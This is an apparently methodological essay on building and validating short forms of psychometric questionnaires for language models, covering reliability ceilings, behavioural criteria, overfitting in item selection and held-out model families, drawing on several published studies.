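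With 25 models, this test is too weak to rule out most short forms. A correlation of .30 between two values has a 95% confidence interval from about −.11 to .62, so very different structures would fit the data.

Song and colleagues use a measure that needs only one model. They calculate the share of variance across the model's 40 ratings that is explained by grouping the items into ten values, written $\eta^2$. The share is high if the model rates the three power items similarly, the four achievement items similarly, and so on. A random grouping of 40 items into ten values would explain 9/39, or .23. The average for the eight models was .53 on the PVQ-40, ranging from .20 for GPT-OSS 20B to .72 for Qwen 2.5 72B. On the BFI-44, the average was .49, compared with .09 by chance.

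They didn't calculate the consistency measure for the PVQ-21 or the BFI-10, since two or three items per construct give too unreliable an estimate. The same problem affects any short form of that length. An evaluator can use the measure on the long form to see how consistently a model treats the items, but can't usefully repeat the check after shortening the form.

### What the consistency may consist of

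Song and colleagues suspected that models answer so consistently because the items practically name the value they measure, and a model can recognise it and answer accordingly. This would be a simpler explanation than stable values, which researchers often infer from such consistency. They showed seven of the models each item with a definition of a value or trait and asked whether the item measures it. They scored the answers with $F_1$, which is 1 if a model says yes to all the right items and no others. The mean was .69 for the PVQ-40, .72 for the PVQ-21, .83 for the BFI-44 and .80 for the BFI-10.

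For the prepared replies to everyday questions in Value Portrait, the mean was .09. Part of that gap probably comes from the labels, since some of the correlations behind them may be due to chance. So a model that doesn't link a reply to achievement may be right. But an analysis of the wording alone shows a similar gap. A program that matched each text to the closest definition picked the intended construct for 77% to 81% of the questionnaire items and 11% to 26% of the replies.

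To test the explanation more directly, Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and the BFI-44 to describe concrete behaviour. For example, "They like to take risks. They are always looking for adventures" became an item about someone who signs up for a cliff jump while the others watch from the shore.

| | PVQ-40 original | PVQ-40 rewritten | BFI-44 original | BFI-44 rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
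| Recognition by models ($F_1$) | .70 | .63 | .85 | .68 |
| Item consistency ($\eta^2$) | .53 | .43 | .49 | .24 |

Consistency fell in all eight models on the BFI-44 ($p=.004$), but in only five of eight on the PVQ-40 ($p=.078$), so the evidence for values is at best suggestive. The rewriting also made the items narrower as well as harder to recognise. An item about a cliff jump covers much less than one about liking risk, and narrow items correlate less with one another even if nobody is guessing what they measure. Separating the two explanations would require items that are equally concrete but still name the value.

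Training seems to strengthen the effect. Song and colleagues compared four models with their base versions, which were trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. On the original PVQ-40 items, $\eta^2$ averaged .42 for the base versions and .61 for the instruction-trained models. On the rewritten items, it averaged .45 for both. The difference went the same way in all four pairs, but with only four pairs the $p$-value can't be lower than .0625. They found no such consistent pattern on the BFI-44.

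### Comparing the profiles with the probabilities of replies

Song and colleagues also tested whether either questionnaire predicts how a model would respond to ordinary users. They gave each model the 104 questions from Value Portrait and calculated the log-probability of each prepared reply, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the reply's successive tokens. A model's benevolence score is the log-probability of the replies associated with benevolence, averaged within each question and then across questions.

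The value rankings from these scores had an average agreement of .31 with the PVQ-40 and .28 with the PVQ-21. For personality traits, the figures were .26 with the BFI-44 and .11 with the BFI-10. In all eight models, the two value questionnaires agreed with each other more than with the probabilities ($p=.004$). The item consistency also disappeared. Replies associated with the same value had no more similar probabilities than randomly grouped replies. Rewriting the questionnaire items raised the agreement to .42 for values and .46 for traits.

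If these probabilities are a fair measure of behaviour, we can learn little from either the long or the short forms about what a model tells its users. But the measure is a sum of log-probabilities, which falls with every additional token, so a value scores lower if its replies happen to be long. When Song and colleagues divided by the number of tokens, the agreement with the questionnaires fell further, to −.04 for the PVQ-40 and −.16 for the PVQ-21. Their main conclusion still holds, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact figure of .31.

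The scores for different values also come from different questions, nine for self-direction and 45 for power, so a value can score low because replies to its questions are hard to predict. The measure uses prepared replies rather than the models' own. Song and colleagues had each model write ten answers to every question and ranked them together with the five prepared replies. For both Gemma models, the most probable prepared reply typically came eleventh, behind all ten of the model's own answers. They describe the measure as lying between a questionnaire and free conversation. It also requires access to token probabilities.

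People's questionnaire scores barely predict which of the same replies they identify with. Among people whose answers were not used to label the replies, the partial correlation was .06 for values and .03 for traits. A clear link would have weakened some of these objections. People's average ratings of the replies showed some grouping by value, while the models' probabilities showed none, so the labels have some meaning. There was no significant grouping by trait.

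The measures differed most when the models were given personas. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as, for example, a man, a woman or a left-wing person, and compared the change in the value profile with how that group differs from others in the European Social Survey. They measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The average similarity over eight personas was .60 for the PVQ-40, .47 for the PVQ-21 and −.03 for the reply probabilities.

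The two questionnaires sometimes produced different results with personas too. For a university-educated persona, the match was .10 on the PVQ-40 and −.42 on the PVQ-21. Anyone who wants to use a short form with personas should therefore compare it with the long form under those same personas, since agreement without personas doesn't guarantee agreement with them.

Song and colleagues' published figures suggest that almost any persona instruction moves the probabilities in the same direction. The changes for the male and female personas have a cosine similarity of .92, and those for the left-wing and right-wing personas .93. Song and colleagues call the changes incoherent because their match with the survey was −.59 for the male persona and .62 for the female one, but the signs apparently differ because the human groups differ in opposite directions. Subtracting the female persona's changes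 from the male persona's removes the common part, but the remainder still hardly matches the survey, at about .08.

### Checking for recognisable items

Song and colleagues didn't select any items, but we can infer from their results a possible risk for anyone who does. If models answer recognisable items more consistently, a method that keeps the most consistent items will tend to keep the most recognisable ones. The resulting short form would have a good alpha and agree well with the long form, but it would mainly measure how strongly each model gives the expected answer to a question about kindness or power.

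One step in this inference is uncertain because Song and colleagues measured consistency between items within a model, whereas alpha and item-total correlations depend on differences between models. The inference holds only if models differ in how strongly they respond to recognisable items, as the comparison with base versions suggests they do. Existing short forms offer little evidence either way, because their designers chose the items with people in mind. The PVQ-21 is slightly easier to recognise than the PVQ-40, while the BFI-10 is slightly harder to recognise than the BFI-44.

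Having experts choose the items can still narrow the scale. Widaman and colleagues note that choosing the most obvious indicators of a construct can do this, and an expert rating how well items fit "benevolence" will probably prefer those that mention helping people.

To check whether the short form kept the items whose values are easiest to recognise, the evaluator can ask a model whether each item of the long form measures each value. For 40 items and ten values, this takes 400 short calls. If the kept items are clearly more recognisable than the dropped ones, the evaluator can swap a few of them for less obvious items on the same topic and see how much the models' ranking changes. A large change would mean that the original ranking depended on how openly the items named their values.

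## Checking the short form against behaviour and other outside evidence

A model can recognise that an item is about kindness, give it the top rating in every run, and still give users unkind advice. No check that uses only the questionnaire can detect this. To use the scores to describe how models act, an evaluator has to observe the models' behaviour and test whether the long and short forms predict it.

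### Building a behavioural criterion

The tasks have to be ones where a model's values can affect its response. Correcting a spreadsheet formula reveals nothing about how much a model values benevolence or power. Requests that set two values against each other are more useful, such as one from a user who can't decide whether to spend the weekend preparing for a promotion interview or helping a friend move house. Nearly every model will be polite about both options, but most will favour one. Each value needs many such tasks on different subjects, so that a model's benevolence score doesn't depend on its response to one subject, such as moving house.

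Scoring criteria shouldn't reuse the questionnaire's wording. A rater who judges whether a reply "shows concern for the people close to you" is more or less answering the benevolence items for the model. It is better to ask which option the reply recommended and whether it mentioned what a friend would lose. Raters also shouldn't know which model wrote the reply.

Next, the evaluator has to find out how reliable the behaviour scores are. If each model gives $s$ replies to each of $p$ prompts, the reliability of its average score is

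$$\rho=\frac{V_M}{V_M+\dfrac{V_{MP}}{p}+\dfrac{V_E}{ps}}$$

Here $V_M$ is the variance between models in their general tendency, $V_{MP}$ is the variance from models reacting differently to particular prompts, and $V_E$ is the remaining variance between replies to the same prompt, including disagreement between raters. Suppose $V_M$ is 1 and the other two are each 4. With 100 replies in total, twenty prompts with five replies each give a reliability of .81, and a hundred prompts with one reply each give .93. Adding new prompts therefore raises reliability more than repeating the same ones.

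A simple way to estimate this reliability is to split the prompts randomly into two halves, correlate the models' scores on the halves, and apply the Spearman-Brown formula for doubling the length. A correlation of .45 between halves gives a reliability of .62. The halves must contain different prompts because, if the evaluator splits the raters instead, a model's reaction to one odd prompt appears in both halves and inflates the estimate.

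### How high the correlation can go

Random error in either measure pulls their correlation towards zero. If $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the questionnaire and the criterion, the correlation to expect is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

Since $r_{\text{true}}$ can't exceed 1, the observed correlation has a ceiling of $\sqrt{\rho_x\rho_y}$. If the criterion has a reliability of .62, the ceiling is .70 for a long form with a reliability of .80, and .64 for a short form with half the items and a reliability of .67. If the true correlation is .50, the evaluator should expect to observe about .35 with the long form and .32 with the short one.

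The questionnaire's reliability in this formula should be calculated from agreement between items, because a ceiling based on agreement between runs would not reflect anything the form lost when it was cut from six items to two.

The larger problem is the small number of models. These are approximate 95% confidence intervals for a correlation across 20 of them, assuming that the models are unrelated:

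| Observed correlation | Interval |
|---|---|
| .00 | −.44 to .44 |
| .35 | −.11 to .69 |
| .50 | .07 to .77 |

The evaluator mostly wants to know whether the short form predicts behaviour as well as the long form does. Because the forms share items and the same models answer both, the sampling errors in their correlations with behaviour largely coincide, so the difference between the two correlations can be estimated more precisely than either one alone. Suppose twenty models answer both forms, the forms correlate .90 with each other, and the long form correlates .35 with behaviour and the short form .32. The confidence interval for the difference of .03 then runs from about −.17 to .23. The evaluator can therefore rule out a very large loss of validity but can't establish that the short form is as good. Narrowing the interval to .05 on either side of the difference would take about 275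 models.

Researchers who study people can recruit enough respondents for this comparison. The Moral Expansiveness Scale measures how widely people extend moral concern by having them rate how much of it each of 30 entities deserves, from relatives to animals and plants. In *Moral expansiveness short form* (2018), Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues cut the list to ten entities and tested both versions against measures of altruistic moral decision-making. They found that the short version predicted these measures as well as the full one did. If its users care about decisions, a short form needs this evidence even when it correlates highly with the full version.

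### Questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three questionnaires designed for humans and paired each questionnaire with a task in which the attitude it measures might show.

| Questionnaire | Task | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (22 items) | Write reference letters for 24 men and 24 women | How much more often gender-stereotyped words appear in letters for the expected gender |
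| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale (8 items) | Recommend five of 20 neighbourhoods to a white or a Black user | Gap in the neighbourhoods' socioeconomic standing |
| MFQ (30 items) | Advise on 227 moral dilemmas | Share of advice that favours the foundation |

The first test measured how often a model kept its answer when the prompt changed. Most models kept their answers to rephrased items about as often as 144 Americans who answered both wordings. Reversing the answer options changed more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, although the larger Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91%. These percentages show which models to distrust, but they aren't reliability coefficients, so they can't go into the ceiling formula.

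The questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Sexism correlated .47 with racism, benevolent sexism (the belief that women are pure and need protection) correlated .43 with the authority foundation, and hostile sexism correlated −.37 with fairness. Jung and colleagues take this as confirmation of the theory, but 17 models are too few to support that claim. The 95% interval around .47 runs from about −.01 to .78, and the intervals around the other two correlations also include zero.

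The behavioural results, from the 16 models that could follow the task instructions, were much worse. Questionnaire scores correlated negatively or weakly positively with behaviour for every construct. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that rejected the prejudiced statements more firmly tended to show more of the corresponding bias in their letters and recommendations. Among people, by contrast, higher sexism scores are associated with harsher evaluations of female job candidates.

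Random variation in the models' behaviour explains little of this. Jung and colleagues publish each model's average behaviour score and its spread over five runs, which imply a reliability for the averages of about .99 for the housing task, .83 for the letters and .74 to .89 for the five moral foundations. These figures show only that a model would get a similar score if it repeated the same task, not that the task measures sexism or care.

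There are reasons to doubt that it does. The letter task counts "communal" words, which are stereotypically female, and the published list of them includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about a woman uses "her" where a letter about a man uses either "him" or "his", so a model that wrote letters that were identical except for the pronouns would still appear to describe women in more communal terms. Part of the difference between models may then come from how often they use pronouns instead of names.

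In the housing task, the gap grows with model size. For Qwen 2.5 it rises from 0.86 in the 7B version to 3.21 in the 72B version, and the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, has almost no gap (0.01). A model that knows little about a city and picks neighbourhoods more or less at random can't steer anyone. If larger models also reject racist statements more consistently, size alone could produce the negative correlation. The bias in the larger models is still real and harmful, but comparing models of similar size would be a better test of whether the questionnaire tracks that bias.

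For the dilemmas, GPT-4o judged which course of action each piece of advice supported and agreed with human labels in 88 of 100 cases. Deciding which action counts as moral is harder. One dilemma is about whether to put down a beloved dog that has seriously injured a child, and the scoring treats sparing the dog as a failure of care. Yet one of the questionnaire's care items is that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person could do. A model could agree with that item and advise sparing the dog out of the same concern for animals, and still look inconsistent.

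### A questionnaire written for language models

Another explanation for these results is that questionnaires written for humans cover the wrong things for models. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 240 statements about habits in which assistants are known to differ, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Twenty-five models from 17 developers rated every statement 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation.

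Contreras then shortened the questionnaire to the 100 items that loaded at least .40 on one of five factors and less than .30 on the others. Their scales measure responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with them), deference, guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness and verbosity. Alpha is at least .93 on every scale, and scores from the first 15 runs correlate at least .965 with scores from the last 15. This is an excellent reduction by the standards of the previous section.

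For the behavioural criterion, Contreras wrote 20 casual user requests, four for each factor, and collected five replies to each from every model, for a total of 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each rated all the replies except those from its own developer's models. The ceilings in the table follow from the reliabilities he reports.

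| Scale | Reliability of human ratings | Ceiling | Questionnaire with human ratings | Questionnaire with model ratings | Human with model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .47 | .68 | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | .31 | .55 | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | .62 | .78 | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .50 | .70 | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .31 | .56 | .40 | .20 | .53 |

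The questionnaire's correlation with human ratings averages .09, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18. People and rating models agree at .51 on average, so the replies contain differences that a good questionnaire could have predicted. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, which people rate more reliably than anything else but which has no visible relation to the models' self-reports. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report puts it slightly below average on guardedness, while people rate it almost two standard deviations above average.

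Verbosity is a partial exception, since .40 is about 71% of its ceiling, but self-reported verbosity correlates only .12 with the number of words a model writes. People seem to rate unrequested disclaimers and offers as well as length, and the scale may track these a little better than it tracks length.

The responsiveness scale correlates .53 with language models' ratings but only .18 with human ratings, so someone who had used only language models as raters would have declared it valid. The difference is just significant ($p=.04$) and is one of five that Contreras could have tested, so it may be chance. But a plausible explanation is that the models answering the questionnaire and the models rating the replies have learned the same idea of what a good assistant sounds like. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the agreement.

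Automatic word counts also need checking against human ratings. Contreras counted phrases that signal refusal, but the count correlated −.42 with human ratings of guardedness, apparently because the phrases matched polite deflections rather than caution. He discarded the measure.

He also reports that an earlier version of the study mistakenly left the items that load negatively on their factor unreversed. The resulting guardedness scores correlated −.42 with the correct ones and positively with behaviour, but the correlation with behaviour disappeared after the correction. Alpha did not reveal the error because he had calculated it on correctly reversed items. One unreversed item would distort scores even more in a form with only two or three items per value.

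The criterion also has weaknesses. People rated only 7 to 19 replies per model, so they judged no model on all 20 requests and compared the models partly on different ones. The reliability estimates split the ratings rather than the requests, which probably makes them too high. If so, the true ceilings are lower than the table suggests. The main weakness is that each score averages over all 20 requests, 16 of which were not designed to elicit the behaviour in question. When Contreras used only the four requests aimed at guardedness, the correlation rose from −.14 to .35, with an interval from −.05 to .62. But the correlation for responsiveness fell to −.42 on its own four requests, where the ratings had no measurable reliability. Four requests per scale are too few for a firm conclusion.

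### Measuring values from free text

If a model's self-descriptions are unreliable, an evaluator can try to infer its values from what it writes. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) do this in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*. A language model breaks a text into short statements of what the writer noticed or cared about, such as handing found money to a police officer. A second model, which they trained for the purpose, estimates the probability that each statement supports a value and the probability that it opposes it. The value's score is the difference between the two probabilities, averaged over the statements relevant to it.

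They applied the method to 17 models and tried to predict which were safer according to SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. Over 30 random splits of the data, a simple classifier was right 85.6% of the time when it used values from free text, 67.8% with ValueBench, which adapts questionnaire items, and 56.7% with ordinary self-report. Guessing would presumably give about 50%.

That comparison favours the free-text method because its texts were replies to 100 prompts from the same benchmark. When a model refuses to explain how to build a weapon, the refusal counts as safe on the benchmark and may also be scored as concern for security on the value measure, in which case both scores reflect the same behaviour. Each of the three percentages is also a method's best result across several theories of values, and with only 17 models, the best result will look better than it should. A fair test would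 use replies to everyday requests and choose the theory in advance.

The method produces more coherent profiles than self-report questionnaires do. Pairs of values from different theories that are expected to be related, such as individualism and self-direction, had an average correlation of .57, compared with .21 for the questionnaires. But Ye and colleagues suggest that this may be because their scoring model learned during training how values relate. In that case, some of the coherence comes from the scoring model and would appear whatever text it scored.

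Ye and colleagues scored 791 human-written blogs both with their method and with an established dictionary that counts value-related words. For the same four broad values, the two sets of scores correlated at only .04 to .09. They show convincingly that the dictionary misreads some passages, so the low agreement isn't necessarily due to a flaw in their method. Still, the choice of scorer can almost completely change who appears to hold which values. An evaluator who validates a short form against free text should therefore score the text in at least two ways and have people rate a sample.

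### Related and unrelated questionnaires

Other questionnaires are an easier source of outside evidence. The short form should correlate much more with measures of similar constructs than with measures of different ones. Such results are easy to misread, as an early comparison shows. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and 68 vignettes. Each vignette describes a specific wrong, such as an athlete taking a shortcut to win a marathon, and the model rates how wrong it is.

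Both models were fairly consistent within at least one instrument. GPT-4's average alpha was .81 on the MFQ and .72 on the vignettes, while Claude's averages were .46 and .91. But the models' scores on the two instruments were almost unrelated. The MFQ scores explained less than 8% of the variance in most vignette scores and about 10% at most, compared with 17% to 38% among people. Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models are hypocrites because they endorse values in the abstract but don't apply them to cases.

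The conclusion doesn't follow, since the respondents were up to 200 runs of the same model. If a model had perfectly stable values, and rated fairness highly and condemned cheating in every run, its scores wouldn't vary, so the MFQ would explain none of the variance in its judgements. The study tests whether a run that rates fairness higher than usual also judges cheating more harshly. An evaluator needs to test many different models to find out whether the MFQ predicts judgements about cases.

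Contreras tested models with 240 direct statements about their habits and with 60 short scenarios he wrote about the same habits, in which the model chooses the reply it would most likely give. Across models, scores from the two formats for the same habit correlated −.07 on average. Each habit had only five scenarios, so the scenario scores may be unreliable. Still, an evaluator who saw such a result for a value questionnaire should doubt that either format measures something general about the models.

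Low correlations with unrelated measures are easier to find and are weaker evidence of validity. Contreras reports that none of the 25 correlations between his scales and the Big Five traits was significant after correction for multiple tests, although the largest was .53. With only 25 models, that correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .17 to .76, so the data can't establish that the scales are distinct from the traits. A more useful check would compare the short form with other things that could explain its scores, such as a model's size, its average rating over all items, or how often it refuses to answer.

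### Steering as a test with a known answer

An evaluator can also tell each model to hold a particular value, as Han and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and check whether the short-form score for that value rises. Each model is compared with itself, so 20 models are usually enough. If the benevolence score rises by 0.5 on average across 20 models, and the rise has a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% interval for the average rise is about 0.3 to 0.7.

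When the evaluator steers a model toward a value, the short form should show about the same rise in that value's score as the long form, and a larger rise for that value than for the others. Han and colleagues' instruction to value benevolence raised GPT-4o's security score far more than its benevolence score, so it failed the second requirement. Models that already give benevolence the top rating can't score any higher on it, so the evaluator should also steer them away from it.

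This test is weak because a model can pass it by matching words. A model told that it values helping others will agree with an item about helping others, which shows only that its answers follow the instruction's wording. Matching words is harder when the instruction describes a character's habits and history without naming the value. Running the behavioural tasks under the same instruction is a better safeguard.

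| What changes under the instruction | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire and behaviour | The items can detect a real difference in the value |
| Questionnaire only | The items respond to the instruction's wording |
| Behaviour only | The items are insensitive or already at the end of the scale |
| Neither | The instruction was too weak |

Song and colleagues' personas mostly fall in the second row, because they shifted questionnaire scores in roughly the way human groups differ but did not shift the probabilities of replies. A result in the first row shows only that the short form can detect a difference as large as the one the instruction creates. Differences between two ordinary models may be much smaller and have other causes.

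Known differences between groups of people can likewise help check a scoring method. In Ye and colleagues' blogs, men scored higher on the five values that earlier research associates more with men, including power and achievement, and women scored higher on benevolence and universalism. The differences were small, at most .06 on a scale from −1 to 1. No comparable list of established differences exists for models, so researchers have to create differences by steering.

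### Human survey data

Evaluators can use human data to tell whether a model's score is high or low compared with people's, but both scores have to come from the same items. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 out of 30 on care in the MFQ, or about 3.4 per item. If a short form keeps three care items on which the same people average 3.9, a model that averages 3.7 on those items would look more caring than they are when compared with their long-form average, but less caring when compared with their average on the short form. Evaluators can recalculate the human average in minutes if the original answers are public, but they have no human reference point for the short form if only the scale averages are available.

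Researchers can use the same data to test whether the short form predicts outside variables among people as well as the long form does. A short form that predicts them less well has probably lost some content. Success with people doesn't carry over to models, as the sexism questionnaire shows.

### Two readings of a weak correlation

When a questionnaire doesn't predict behaviour, either the questionnaire is invalid for models or the behavioural criterion is poor. The questionnaire may be invalid because developers train models to describe themselves in a certain way, and this training has little influence on what the models do in other contexts. Contreras considers this the simplest explanation of his results. It fits the guardedness scale particularly well, since a developer has obvious reasons to shape what a model says about its own caution. It would also explain why human constructs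 and constructs designed for models give similar results.

The second reading is that the tasks are too few, too narrow or badly scored. The pronouns in the word list and the dog in the care dilemma support this view, as does the change in guardedness when only the relevant requests count. It is also hard to predict from a questionnaire how people will behave in a single situation, and psychologists usually get better predictions when they average behaviour over many situations.

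The evidence favours the first reading, though not by enough to rule out a modest relationship. A poor criterion should not correlate with anything, but human and model raters agreed quite well about the same replies. The studies also used very different tasks, so each would need a separate fault to hide a strong relationship. However, nobody has yet tested a value questionnaire on several dozen models with a hundred relevant tasks per value. To test a particular questionnaire further, an evaluator can add relevant tasks and score them in a second way. If the criterion becomes more reliable and the correlation stays near zero, the questionnaire is at fault.

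Until then, the evaluator can still report how models answer the questionnaire, which may be worth knowing for its own sake or for spotting changes between versions. But a high benevolence score does not yet justify saying that a model treats people well.

### How a short form inherits the problem

Shortening can't repair a questionnaire that doesn't predict behaviour, but it can make the problem harder to see, because the short form arrives with new and impressive statistics. Contreras's guardedness scale has 16 items and an alpha of .94. By the formulas for an average choice of items, a four-item version would have an alpha of .79 and correlate .92 with the full scale. Most researchers would accept those figures. If the four items differ from the full scale only in ways unrelated to behaviour, the expected correlation with human ratings is the product of the two correlations:

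$$.92\times(-.14)\approx-.13$$

The short form would be almost exactly as uninformative about caution as the long form, and every internal check would count that as success.

A particular choice of items can do better or worse than this. If the short form correlates $r_{SL}$ with the long form and the long form correlates $r_{LB}$ with behaviour, the short form's correlation with behaviour must lie within

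$$r_{SL}\,r_{LB}\pm\sqrt{(1-r_{SL}^2)(1-r_{LB}^2)}$$

In the guardedness example, a short form that correlates .92 with the long form could correlate with behaviour anywhere from −.52 to .26, however well its items were chosen. The range is only a little narrower when the long form predicts behaviour well. If the long form correlated .50 with behaviour, a short form that correlated .92 with it could correlate anywhere from .12 to .80 with behaviour, and the evaluator could find the actual value only by testing the short form against behaviour.

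## Overfitting to the models used for selection

When an evaluator tests many short forms against behaviour and keeps the one that correlates best, part of that correlation is luck. Random error in a small set of models raises the correlations of some forms, and choosing the highest correlation favours those forms. The errors differ on new models, so the lucky part disappears.

### The best of 1,000 forms

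Suppose 20 unrelated models take a questionnaire and no candidate form has any true relation to behaviour. The observed correlations still scatter around zero. Fisher's transformation, $z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, makes the scatter roughly normal with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{20-3}=.243$. The largest of 1,000 independent normal values lies on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean, so the best of 1,000 independent forms would have about

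$$z=3.24\times .243=.79,\qquad r=\tanh(.79)=.66$$

The same calculation gives the expected best correlation for other numbers of forms and models:

| Independent forms tried | 20 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | .36 | .15 |
| 100 | .54 | .25 |
| 1,000 | .66 | .32 |

Real candidate forms share items, so 1,000 of them offer fewer than 1,000 independent chances to overfit. A PVQ40 value with four items has only six possible pairs, however many whole forms the computer tries. The 16-item guardedness scale that Contreras wrote for language models has 1,820 possible four-item versions. If its items were uncorrelated, the best version would correlate about .55 with an unrelated criterion across 20 models. But the scale's alpha of .94 implies an average correlation of about .50 between items, so all the versions give similar scores. The best would therefore reach only about .25, roughly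 what the best of four independent forms would reach. Overfitting is a greater risk when the items correlate weakly, or when the evaluator also tries several behavioural tasks or scoring rules and reports the best combination.

Selection inflates agreement with the long form in the same way. If all six item pairs for such a four-item value truly correlate .86 with the full scale, the best pair could easily correlate .92 in a sample of 20 models. The .92 is only a rough guide because the pairs aren't independent.

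### Related models

If the 20 models come from five families of four, and models in the same family answer almost identically, the evaluator effectively has five respondents. The best of 1,000 independent forms would then correlate about .98 with behaviour by chance.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, trace such similarity to shared base models, overlapping training data and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. They study how well a random subset of a benchmark's items estimates the score on the whole benchmark. A subset that happens to be easy is easy for all similar models, so their errors go in the same direction. The average error over $M$ models has a standard deviation of

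$$s=c\,\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

where $c$ depends on how many items the subset keeps, $\sigma$ is the spread of one model's scores over the items, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two models' scores over the items. With $\rho=.40$, going from 20 models to 1,000 reduces $s$ by less than 4%. If the models were unrelated, it would fall by 86%. Likewise, if a short form keeps the milder power items, adding similar models to the test doesn't average out the resulting rise in power scores.

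Setting models aside at random doesn't make them independent of the models used for selection. If an evaluator holds out four of the 20 models this way, a held-out model still has a close relative among the selection models 99.9% of the time. The short form may then pass the held-out test only because the evaluator fitted it to nearly the same answers.

### Repeating the selection on held-out families

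A stricter test treats the whole selection procedure as the thing to be tested:

1. Sort the models into families by developer and base model.
2. Set one family aside. With the other models only, repeat every step that uses models' answers, including screening items, choosing the item cost, running the search and picking between its results.
3. Compare short and long scores in the family set aside, and correlate the short scores with behaviour once all families have had their turn.
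4. Select again using only the older models, and test the result on the newest ones.
5. Select the final form using all the models.

Leaks usually happen in the second step. If an evaluator drops weak items using all 20 models and then holds out a family, that family's answers have already influenced the selection. The same applies to any held-out sample used to choose between forms. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) includes a random search that avoids this problem. It draws 10,000 subsets of questions, fits a prediction for each on 75% of the available models, and keeps the subset with the lowest error on the other 25%. With 30 models, the search picks the best of 10,000 subsets using only seven or eight models, so the lowest error is bound to underestimate the error on new models. Bowyer and colleagues therefore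 measure the final error on separate test models.

Model families are sometimes hard to identify. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, assigns many models to families by name and notes that a modified model with an uninformative name stays in the training data when its family is held out. The test then underestimates how much accuracy drops on an unseen family.

Cross-validation of this kind tests the selection procedure, because each round may select different items. The evaluator can test the final form only on models released later. The number of model families also limits what the evaluator can conclude. If the selected form beats the average random form in all six families, the one-sided $p$-value is .016, but it rises to .11 if the form wins in only five.

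### Random forms as a baseline

If a selected short form differs from the long form by .30 points on average in the held-out models, and random short forms differ by .32, selection has helped very little. The random forms must have the same number of items for each value and follow the same content rules, because otherwise the selected form may do better simply by covering every value. If the models have already answered the long form, the evaluator can score 1,000 random forms without any more model calls.

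Random baselines are often surprisingly strong. In *SimBA*, Subramani, Gomez and Diab (2025) look for small sets of datasets that rank models almost as the full benchmark does, with a correlation of at least .95. On HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, their method needs one dataset, while random choice needs 2.5 on average. On MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects, the figures are one and 2.3. On BigBenchLite, whose datasets have less in common, random choice needs 25.2 datasets. The best of their nine similarity measures needs 21, but two need more than 40.

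They also report almost no error when predicting the scores of held-out models. But they split the models at random, which left six test models for HELM, and did not separate them by family or release date. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the predictions would be for a new model family.

Ling and colleagues compared item-selection methods on 44 text benchmarks, keeping 2% to 50% of the items. Scores on random subsets differed from the full score by 3.47 percentage points on average. Only one of the five existing selection methods did better, with an average error of 3.23 points, and the worst had an average error of 20.98. Most random subsets have small errors, but a few have much larger ones, so an evaluator who draws a single random form could get one of those.

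### How often the same items return

Repeating the selection also shows how much the choice of items depends on which models were used. If a form keeps two of four items per value, chance alone would select each item half the time. An item selected in 19 of 20 rounds is probably a good choice, while one selected in 11 is close to chance and could as well have been left out. These frequencies make the selection look more stable than it is, because the rounds share most of their models.

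A short form isn't necessarily worse because the selected items change from one subsample to another. Smola repeatedly selected five benchmarks from a table of 118 models, using a different subsample each time. Any two selections usually shared only one or two benchmarks, yet they predicted held-out models about equally well. The evaluator can then choose among the items by content, but can't claim to have found the best ones.

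The same applies to the spread of results over rounds. Smola corrects for the overlap between training sets, which makes the confidence intervals 2.6 times as wide as those from a calculation that treats the 50 rounds as independent.

### Held-out tests of ability benchmarks

Most available tests of subset selection on models use measures of ability. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) selected the most informative items, according to item response theory, from 29,309 items answered by 12 models. It compared each subset's ranking of the models with the ranking from all items using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The 200 most informative items reached .53. Accounting for uncertainty in each item's difficulty raised this to .77, but random subsets of the same size reached about .87. Neither selection method reliably beat random choice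 at any length.

Mandujano Reyes attributes this result to the test, because the same statistical model produces the full ranking and scores the subsets, so almost any reasonable subset can reproduce that ranking. This explains why random items did well, but not why informative items did much worse. A more likely explanation is that 12 models are too few to estimate which items are informative, and that the chosen items concentrate on too narrow a range of ability.

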